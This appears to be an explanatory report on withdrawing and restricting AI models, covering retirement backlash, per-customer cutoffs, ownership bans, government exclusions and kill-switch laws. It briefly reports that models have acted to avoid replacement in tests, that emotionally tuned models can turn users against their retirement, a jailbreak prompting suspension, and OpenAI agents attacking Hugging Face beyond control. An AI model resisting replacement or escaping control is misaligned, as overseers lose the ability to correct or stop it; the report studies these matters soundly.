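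Lai also tested whether the loss of choice led people with private grievances to campaign. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Expressions of grief and attachment hardly differed between the two groups. Lai treats this as an association, not proof of a cause. Even the association is a little overstated, because the study counts demands for choice as demands for rights, and people who complain about losing a choice are likely to ask for it back. The pattern is clearest in only 31 posts with words such as "forced", about half of which demanded rights. Among the 41 posts that described the lost choice in milder terms, the share was no higher than in the rest of the sample.

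The study can't show how many people wanted GPT-4o back. Lai collected posts from a protest hashtag, so people who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change would rarely appear. Only 381 accounts wrote all the posts, averaging almost four each. People also write differently for an audience, as Lai acknowledges, and a post about the model curing someone's anxiety isn't medical evidence. The posts all date from August 2025, so they can't show how users reacted in February.

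*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined far more posts, about 57,400 that its method could classify. The two largest themes, users' experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI, together made up 30%. The larger sample gives a better picture of what the movement discussed, but it still includes only posts from people who joined the movement.

It is also unclear whether the successors were colder, as many users said. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) argues that they were not less empathetic, and reports that nobody had published a measurement of this before. Users may still have noticed a real difference in tone or habits and called it a lack of empathy. The paper also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. If so, giving in to every protest would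 reward companies for building models that people can't give up.

OpenAI generally retires models because it has released others that it considers safer and more capable. An email to developers, copied in *Deprecation notice*, also mentions better reliability and a simpler choice of models. These are fair reasons to retire GPT-4o eventually, but they don't explain why people who used it in ChatGPT got 15 days' notice when developers got three months for the same model. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry part of a relationship over to a new one. The simplest improvement would be to give app users as much notice as developers get. Someone who believes that Rui exists only in GPT-4o would still lose Rui, but they would have time to say goodbye, which some people in Lai's sample said they had wanted.

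### What happens to preserved models

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it lists several drawbacks. Users lose models they value, and researchers can no longer compare old models with new ones. Retirement also poses a safety risk because a model may act to avoid being replaced, as some have in tests. It could also harm the models' own welfare if they can have interests that matter morally, but nobody knows whether they can.

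To reduce these problems, Anthropic keeps the old weights and has promised to interview each model before retiring it. Staff ask the model about its development and use, and record its answers, including any preferences about future models. Anthropic hasn't promised to act on those preferences. The interviews take little effort and might matter if models turn out to have interests. But a model's answers depend heavily on its training and on how the questions are worded, so they are weak evidence of what it wants, if it wants anything.

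Preserving a model's weights changes very little for customers, who can't download the stored weights or send requests to them. Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". If somebody complains in 2028 about a claim that Sonnet 4.5 assessed, the insurer won't be able to rerun the claim to see what went wrong, so it needs its own record of the file, the prompt, the answer and the exact model version. Anthropic could in principle rerun the claim, but it hasn't promised to do that for customers.

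Published weights are much more useful in a planned retirement. AWS plans to end several of Meta's Llama models on Bedrock on 30 March 2027, but customers who want to keep exactly the same model can run their own copy.

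## Can access be cut for some organisations and kept for others?

A provider can cut off some organisations and keep serving others, as long as it can tell them apart. Each request to a hosted model includes a key, which the provider's software checks before running the model, so an administrator can easily cut off access by blocking the key. Working out which keys belong to the organisations to be cut off is much harder.

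### What a provider knows about its customers

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. All four already control access by customer, for a whole organisation, one project inside it or a single access key. Providers also hold payment details and can see each request's network address, which gives a rough location, but they usually have to look up who owns a company.

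| What the provider checks | Whom it can cut off | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Key | One program or project | The customer uses the same key for several products, or has other keys |
| Account | The person or team that signed up | Five colleagues share one login, or one person opens five accounts |
| Organisation | All of a company's projects and keys | A subsidiary or an employee signed up separately |
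| Payment details | Everyone who pays with the same card or bank account | A reseller pays for hundreds of customers; a banned customer uses another card |
| Location | Everyone whose requests come from one country | A VPN (a service that relays traffic through another country) hides the user's location |
| Ownership | Companies with particular owners | The sign-up form doesn't ask, or the company has changed hands since |

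These checks may give correct information about the wrong organisation. Suppose a company sells accounting software to 2,000 small firms and uses a single key to send all their questions to a model. The model's provider is ordered to cut off three of the firms. On its own, it can only block all 2,000 or none, because it sees them as one customer. It can ask the software company to block the three, which works if the company is willing and can do it in time.

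Cloud platforms cause a similar problem. A business that uses Claude through Google Cloud has its account with Google, which may know more about the business than Anthropic does. According to Ansari, Google also applies its own rules to the models it hosts. For some powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Fable, it keeps logs of prompts and answers for 60 days, however long the model's provider keeps data. A customer that Anthropic has banned could still use Claude through a cloud platform unless Anthropic and the platform compare their lists.

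Location settings can also be mistaken for limits on who has access. Anthropic lets customers choose whether a model runs in the United States or anywhere in the world, but this only determines where the machines are, so a user in Beijing could send a request to a machine in Ohio.

A provider can therefore target a restriction only as precisely as its identity data allows when the order arrives. Anthropic cut off all of Fable 5's users because it couldn't sort them by nationality. A provider can start asking for passports after it receives an order, but until users supply them, it has to block either too many people or too few.

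The provider could also guess users' nationalities from their network addresses and language settings, but it could make many mistakes. Suppose an order covers 2% of a provider's million users, or 20,000 people. The provider's method identifies 80% of them, but also wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. The provider would correctly block 16,000 people, miss 4,000 and wrongly block 29,400. Almost two thirds of the people it blocked would not be covered by the order.

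### The privacy cost of knowing more

Providers could avoid some of these mistakes by collecting more data, but a database of millions of passports is a valuable target for thieves. Governments may also demand the records for other purposes, and people without the right documents lose access. Ansari reports that Anthropic already collects identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances, but none of the four companies' ordinary account checks is as thorough as a bank's full identity check.

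Checking identity once at sign-up is less intrusive than monitoring what people ask, but a provider may have to study how people use an account to find out whether it is shared or borrowed. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. Customers also have good reasons to want less monitoring. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, but approved customers can arrange for it to retain no data, which leaves an investigator without logs that might have helped identify who was behind an account.

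A specialist firm could check a user's passport and answer the provider's question with only "yes" or "no", so that the provider never holds the document. This protects privacy well, but the provider has to know in advance what to ask. A record that a user is over 18, for example, doesn't show their nationality. It seems reasonable to collect little information about users of ordinary models and more about users of models that could help someone attack a power grid, since fewer people need those models and the harm from a mistake is greater.

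### Who has a procedure for suspending one customer

Ansari's list includes an "off-switch", meaning that a platform should have documented procedures for slowing a customer down after signs of misuse, suspending a particular customer or workspace, retiring a model version with notice, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe.

On the evidence in this entry, Anthropic is the only one of the four companies with a documented procedure for suspending a single customer. Its usage policy describes slowing a customer's access, then suspending it, then ending it. Its Safeguards Team makes these decisions. Google has procedures for obtaining a customer's consent to special terms for certain models and for revoking access to those models. For OpenAI and AWS, the entry cites only procedures for retiring models or services. The entry gives no example of a procedure for shutting down a whole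 platform.

OpenAI and AWS can also block customers, since both control access by account. But without a published procedure, a customer can't easily find out what might get it suspended or whom to contact afterwards. Ansari rates the off-switch as "currently deployable", which means only that a major provider uses the basic technology, but rates it as inadequate against a government that runs models on its own machines.

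### Anthropic's rule on ownership

Anthropic's terms had long barred the use of Claude in certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies could get access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) prohibited this in September 2025. The new rule excludes companies controlled from those regions, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. Anthropic argued that such owners can face legal demands to share data or help intelligence services, and feared that they would use Claude to improve competing models.

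The 50% test is unclear when ownership is indirect or split among several investors. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60% of a firm in Germany. Multiplying the two shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the German firm, but it can probably control that firm through the Singaporean one. The rule's wording about control suggests that it covers the German firm. The rule may also cover a start-up in which three unconnected Chinese investors each hold 20%, although none of them controls it. To apply the rule, Anthropic would need to know each customer's full chain of shareholders and check it again whenever shares changed hands.

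Anthropic's ownership rule took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that it also covered customers who used Claude through cloud companies. Anthropic's announcement did not explain how it would check ownership or how a company could appeal. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) quotes an executive who put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". If an affected subsidiary had built a product on Claude, the product's users would also have lost Claude, even if they lived in another country and did not know who owned the subsidiary.

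Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, relaying a Financial Times report, says that Chinese firms got around the rule using overseas subsidiaries, cloud services, VPNs and account workarounds. Anthropic said it was improving its detection and closing the accounts it found. The report is second-hand, but the methods are plausible because each one hides the owner behind a legitimate-looking customer, so companies that were honest about their ownership probably lost access first.

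### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding program that lets developers choose between models from several companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day.

OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It accused Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract. It also cited Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI, another part of SpaceX, had violated its terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had trained its own models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of doing anything wrong, but their contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited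 time after a change of owner.

OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the maximum under the contract, but refused to supply any new models in the meantime. This was a sensible way to combine a restriction with notice, because developers could finish work that relied on the existing models while OpenAI kept more powerful ones from an owner it distrusted.

OpenAI acknowledged that developers would be the people most affected. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), they could switch to another company's model inside Cursor, install OpenAI's own coding extension, or enter their own OpenAI key in Cursor's settings. With their own key, they would keep the chat and agent features but lose OpenAI's models in other features, such as autocomplete and agents that run in the cloud. They would also pay OpenAI separately, because a ChatGPT subscription doesn't cover this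 use.

Access depends largely on whose API key a request carries. OpenAI can end its contract with Cursor and still serve an individual developer who uses their own key in Cursor's software. This may not fully address OpenAI's worry, since the answers would still appear inside software that SpaceX owns.

Cursor co-founder Michael Truell wrote that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). More than 5% of users could notice the loss, since the share would also be 5% if a fifth of users sent a quarter of their requests to OpenAI. Truell added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". OpenAI's announcement mentioned no appeal, but Truell said the two companies were talking.

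Engadget reports that Cursor could choose an earlier end date. All these accounts date from before 12 November, so they show what OpenAI planned but not whether it cut off access that day. Anthropic made the opposite decision, and its co-founder Tom Brown said the company would keep increasing the computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

### The US government and Anthropic

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the customer excluded the provider. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that Hegseth issued a formal determination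 on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Pentagon staff stood to lose Claude, as did staff at the State Department and other civilian agencies. Contractors have a harder job. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that they may have to find every direct or indirect use of Anthropic's products in government work, report it and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. The restriction applies to work done under the contract, and the law firm expects disputes over ordinary business functions to depend on the facts of each case.

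An engineering firm might have 300 employees, 40 of whom work on a Pentagon contract. If those 40 have their own project and keys, the firm can switch off Claude for them in an afternoon, and the other 260 can keep using it. If all 300 share one key, the firm has to separate the 40 first or cut off everyone. The firm also has to check whether any software it bought for the Pentagon team runs on Claude.

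A removal period of 180 days is long compared with the other cases. But the government announced its decision four days before the formal determination, and 17 former national security officials argued in a court filing that it had skipped the required review. They described this as "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

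Anthropic could at least go to court, and it brought two cases because the government had used two different laws. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reports that the court's injunction is permanent. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given it a chance to object. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic's objections changed none of the findings.

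The exclusion therefore still binds contractors. In mid-October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Such requests usually fail, but the law firm thinks this one has a better chance than most. Contractors that had built their work on Claude are waiting on a lawsuit to which they aren't a party.

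### What Italians did when ChatGPT disappeared

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT offers a rare chance to measure what happens when a provider cuts off one group and keeps serving others. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy at the end of March and restored access about four weeks later. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept access throughout, so their output gives some idea of what Italian programmers would have produced without the ban.

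The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) made this comparison in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, using the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences, so a drop that occurred everywhere, such as one caused by a holiday, wouldn't be counted as an effect of the ban. They estimated that Italian output fell by about half on the first two working days and then recovered.

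Kreitmeir and Raschky also used data on web searches and on Tor, software that hides a user's location, to compare Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same trend before the ban. Italians' use of tools for getting around the block rose significantly. The researchers concluded that people quickly found ways back in, and that searching for them had disrupted people's work.

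The estimate that output fell by half is hard to believe as a measure of how much programmers needed ChatGPT, which was only four months old. Even if programmers responsible for 30% of Italian output had been using it and all of them had stopped work, output would have fallen by only 30%. Some of the drop may be due to chance or to something about those two days in Italy that the comparison didn't remove.

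The same economists later published a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), with more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. These results are so different that the earlier figure is not a sound basis for estimating the effect of cutting off a customer today. The evidence that people turned to circumvention tools is more useful, because it fits what reportedly happened after Anthropic's ownership rule. A block based on location mainly stops people who are unable or unwilling to get around it.

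### Designing access that can be cut in one place

Providers should decide before an emergency who will keep access. A hospital's allowlist entry might contain its legal name and owners, the models and keys it uses, a contact who answers at night, and the date someone last checked the entry. Entries should expire after a year, because owners and contacts change. In the emergency scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, the company also contacts safety-critical customers outside the allowlist and discusses which other systems they could use.

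An allowlist is useful only if it contains the facts that an order depends on. A trusted hospital with foreign nurses wouldn't qualify if an order excluded all foreign nationals. But the hospital knows its employees' nationalities, which the provider doesn't know. If the order allowed it, the provider could keep the hospital connected on condition that the hospital blocked access for the affected staff and confirmed this in writing. This avoids sending thousands of personnel records to the provider, but it depends on the hospital blocking access properly.

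Each organisation and each product should have its own credentials. The accounting software company could create a separate key for each of its 2,000 clients, which is easy to automate. If that is impractical, it could attach a scrambled but stable label for the client to each request, so that the provider can block one client without learning its name. A dishonest reseller could still label one client's requests as another's, so the contract should let the provider inspect the reseller's records.

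The provider can test this with two invented client firms behind the same reseller. It blocks one firm, then checks that the blocked firm's requests fail with an error explaining the suspension and that the other firm's requests still succeed. It should repeat the test through each cloud platform to find any gaps before a real customer does, such as a blocked firm regaining access through Google Cloud.

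Contracts should say when the provider may restrict a customer, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, and how much notice it will give. The notice should state which keys are affected, why, when the cut will happen and where to appeal. It should also include a short explanation that the customer can forward to its own users, who otherwise see only a broken product. When someone is using an account for an attack, the provider has to block it first and explain afterwards. In a dispute over ownership, the provider can usually delay the cut, perhaps keeping existing models available while withholding new ones, as OpenAI did with Cursor.

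Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear each appeal, and the provider needs enough reviewers. In the nationality example, 29,400 people were wrongly blocked. If they all appealed and each reviewer could handle 40 cases a day, 50 reviewers would need about 15 working days. A provider that relies on guesses should count this delay as part of the harm its mistakes cause, and should hear appeals from hospitals and similar customers first.

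A customer that loses access to the model should still be able to download its data, including stored files, prompts, conversation histories and fine-tuning examples. Unless a court has frozen the data, the provider could issue a separate download-only credential that works for 30 days. It should send this credential to the contact on file, because whoever is logged in may be the intruder who caused the suspension. Customers should copy the data to their own storage every week, since a provider that no longer trusts them may be slow to respond.

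## Who may order a withdrawal, and what does the law require?

A provider that can cut off one customer cleanly still needs the right to do so, and anyone who orders the cutoff needs the right to order it. Perez asks four questions about any stop: what people can technically stop and what harm that might cause, who may order it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree.

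In the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it was clear that Anthropic could cut off access within hours. But the company and the government disagreed about who should decide, whether one jailbreak was enough evidence, and whose assessment of the model should prevail.

### Who can stop what

| Who orders the stop | What the order can reach | Usual authority | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
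| Deployer | Its own product, agent software and keys | Ownership of the system | The model, and other companies' systems |
| Provider | The model on machines it controls; customers' accounts | Contracts and usage policies | Published weights that others hold; work the agent has already sent elsewhere |
| Cloud company | Machines it rents out; models on its platform | Contracts with customers and providers | The same model on another platform |
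| Court | The parties to a case | The law under which someone brought the claim | Copies held by people outside the case |
| Government agency | Whatever a particular law covers | That law | Systems and companies outside that law |

Deployers and providers rarely need permission to stop their own systems, though they may owe customers compensation if a contract promised uninterrupted service. Cloud companies are in a similar position, but governments have given them little attention. Perez examined forty laws, standards and policies on AI and found none that covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on. An official who wants a data centre to disconnect an agent has to ask for cooperation or find a more general law.

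Cooperation can work, but it is fragile. After the Conficker worm began spreading across the internet in late 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

A court can order a company to stop using a system, but only after somebody brings a case. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Agencies can sometimes require deletion as well. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent, and relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so. An outsider can't easily confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model, since anyone with access to the weights can copy them quickly.

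Agencies that oversee one industry often have the strongest powers to order a withdrawal. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 on preliminary evidence, and California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021. No American agency has a comparable power over a language model that a bank, a hospital and a shop all use.

### The EU AI Act

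The AI Act divides the job of stopping a system among several parties. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores loan applications or sorts job candidates.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act doesn't define a safe state. If a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to tell the distributors and, where relevant, the deployers.

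Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend its own use of a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

The national authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system that breaks the rules, within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority has to act itself. It can also demand changes to a system that follows the rules but is still dangerous. The Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system, so an authority can get a running system switched off, though perhaps not quickly enough in an emergency. Perez correctly stresses that no authority may press the Article 14 stop button, but this point alone understates the authorities' power.

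The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which many different products are built on. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power applies to the European market, so a provider could comply and keep serving customers elsewhere.

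The EU's high-risk rules don't yet apply to most companies. National Law Review reported in July that the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, had postponed the high-risk duties.

| Provision | Who acts | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14: stop function | Provider | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery |
| Article 20: correction, withdrawal or recall | Provider | The same dates |
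| Article 26: suspension of use | Deployer | The same dates |
| Articles 79 to 83: orders about dangerous or non-compliant systems | National authority | Since 2 August 2026, though the high-risk duties they enforce come later |
| Article 93: restriction or withdrawal of a general-purpose model | European Commission | Since 2 August 2026 |

Suppose a bank in Lyon uses a vendor's software to score loan applications in 2028, and the software runs on a third company's model. A loan officer notices that the software rejects nearly everyone from one district. If the bank has reason to think the software endangers applicants' rights, the bank must stop using it and tell the vendor and the French authority. The vendor must then decide whether the software breaks the Act and, if so, correct or withdraw it. A bank in Turin that uses the same software may keep using it until someone contacts the bank.

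The bank in Lyon decides for itself whether it has "reason to consider" the software a risk, though it knows much less about the software than the vendor does. If the bank had sold the software under its own name, it would count as the provider and would have to withdraw the system itself, even though the vendor still ran the machines. The vendor would owe it information and technical access, but mainly so that the bank could show that the software complies with the Act. Perez also notes that nobody in this chain has to confirm that a system has actually stopped. The bank's contract should therefore require the vendor to stop the system within a set time when asked, and to prove that it has done so.

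### The legal basis of the June directive

The US government has not published the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or stated its legal basis. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concludes that the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

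That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that a certain export now needs a licence. The requirement in such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. Commerce has often used these letters to stop American companies from selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security, it had never used one as broadly as in June, when the order covered every foreign national in the world. Rozenshtein adds that the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

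The legal dispute is about what Anthropic was exporting. Export law fits a model's weights best, because they are technology that someone could send abroad. But Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, so a control on the weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it might need to fix the jailbreak.

The models' answers may themselves have counted as exports. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks, so working attack code from Fable 5 might qualify. However, Harvard Law Review points out that the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models, not on particular answers, and didn't specify which controlled items their answers would help with. Many of the answers that worried officials also hadn't been generated yet, and the bureau that runs export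 controls has said that potential access to information doesn't count as releasing it.

The government could also argue that using the model from abroad is itself an export, but export controls have traditionally not applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to clarify unclear law.

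Commerce could still defend the order as a precaution. If Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block dangerous answers, a ban on all foreign access might be the only sure way to prevent an illegal export. That argument depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and the two sides never agreed on that. Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead. The Biden administration had briefly listed model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

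The order therefore had a plausible basis in existing law, but only under a new and rather strained interpretation. It was also in tension with Executive Order 14,409, which the president had signed shortly before. The executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine new models before release, and stated that the arrangement did not authorise mandatory licensing.

The government doesn't always need a legal order. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 the same month, under protest, because officials asked it to. Perez notes that the officials' influence rested on voluntary agreements.

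### American proposals for a shutdown power

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would create a "shutdown-capability standard" and a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The second phrase resembles the title of O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 paper, and the bill, like the paper, includes several measures short of a full shutdown.

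A bipartisan bill would require some AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, end customers' access, suspend one account or pattern of use, and shut the system down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

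The department could order such measures after certain incidents. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists a loss of control over a model, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. It could then go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

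A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, which is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it might decide it could afford to disobey for a week while its lawyers contested the order.

The bill probably wouldn't have allowed the June suspension, because nobody had reported any deaths, large losses or loss of control. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting its conditions, since OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents. But Tom's Hardware describes the power as applying to deployed models, and OpenAI was still testing those agents internally. The department might have had to argue during an attack about whether they counted as deployed. Perez points out that the department could only give orders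 to the company that runs the technology, not to the cloud companies whose machines it uses.

The bill had one cosponsor and was with a House subcommittee when Perez wrote in October. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button", according to IT Brew. Representative Thomas Kean has introduced another kill switch bill in the House. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described all such measures as proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

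On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that his office said would accelerate independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", so the switch doesn't exist yet. A governor can direct state agencies, but generally can't give them new powers over private companies without the legislature. In 2024, Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

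California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York will from January 2027. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the officials who receive the report any power to stop the model.

### Korea's emergency shutdown and other Asian laws

South Korea has had a shutdown provision since 2020. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless there is "good cause" not to.

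However, companies don't have to build a shutdown function. The science minister may publish minimum protective measures that include one, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company without a working switch might claim that as good cause for not shutting its system down. Any of the central agencies can make a request, so two agencies could make conflicting requests to a company in the same emergency.

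Korea's newer AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. It lets the minister order a company to stop breaking the law's safety rules, but only after an investigation. It also funds research into how emergency shutdown might work in practice, six years after Korea passed the original shutdown provision.

Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and government agencies can order a suspension or recall when necessary. In China, providers of chatbots that imitate human companions must limit or stop the service if they find a major security threat, and keep the records. Chinese regulators can order a provider that refuses to correct violations to stop the service.

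### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez used cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately coded 1,400 of them under the same written instructions. Perez excluded 187 in which AI played only a minor part and found that nobody had stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%.

In the other 241 cases, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, agencies ordered a stop 58 times, courts ordered one 41 times, and platforms or cloud companies cut off the system 34 times. Built-in technical controls, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped the system in only 32 cases.

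Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where it wasn't stopped. In 340, someone had the means and didn't use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but he judges that legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. He concludes that the problem is mostly legal and institutional, except for physical harms and agents.

Early stops that are not recorded in the database could lower the 80% figure a great deal, and nobody knows how many there are. If engineers had switched off another 1,000 faulty systems before anyone was hurt, the share without a stop would fall to about 44%.

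Perez doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already over. After a security robot at a Californian shopping mall knocked down a small child in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but he doesn't count this as a stop. By the same rule, a fatal crash that lasts a second can hardly ever count as stopped. The 80% therefore includes incidents in which a dangerous system kept running and incidents in which there was nothing left to interrupt, so it doesn't mean that companies ignored four out of five problems.

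Using language models as coders seems to be a smaller problem. The two models agreed in 80% of cases about what, if anything, had stopped the system. Of the 677 incidents that both coded identically on every question, 82.6% had no stop, close to the overall result. The models could still have made the same mistakes, and they read at most eight news reports per incident, which might not mention a quiet shutdown. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

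The judgements about stops that never happened are much less reliable. The models gave the same answer in only 60% of these cases, and Perez reports a chance-adjusted agreement score of 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Their answers often differed on whether a stop had been available or merely possible. If a company could have switched off its chatbot but no law required it to, either answer is defensible. After Perez settled the disagreements, his final data contained no incident in which a stop was "not feasible even in principle". But his rule for the last disputed cases favoured treating a stop as feasible, so this doesn't show that someone could have stopped every system.

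Perez also decided part of the legal result in advance by instructing the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases of missing legal authority. Without those cases, 175 legal gaps and 126 technical ones remain, and the legal share falls from 80% to 58%. Many of the 331 might have counted as legal gaps anyway, because a law can require platforms to remove a deepfake. Still, the evidence that legal gaps are more common than technical ones is stronger than the evidence for a four-to-one ratio.

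There is much less evidence about agents. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved systems that Perez classed as agentic, and many of those systems were cars and robots. Among the agentic incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, he found 30 technical gaps and five legal ones. Only six of the technical gaps involved software agents, so we can infer very little from the study about the shop's refund agent.

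### What the rules and company policies cover

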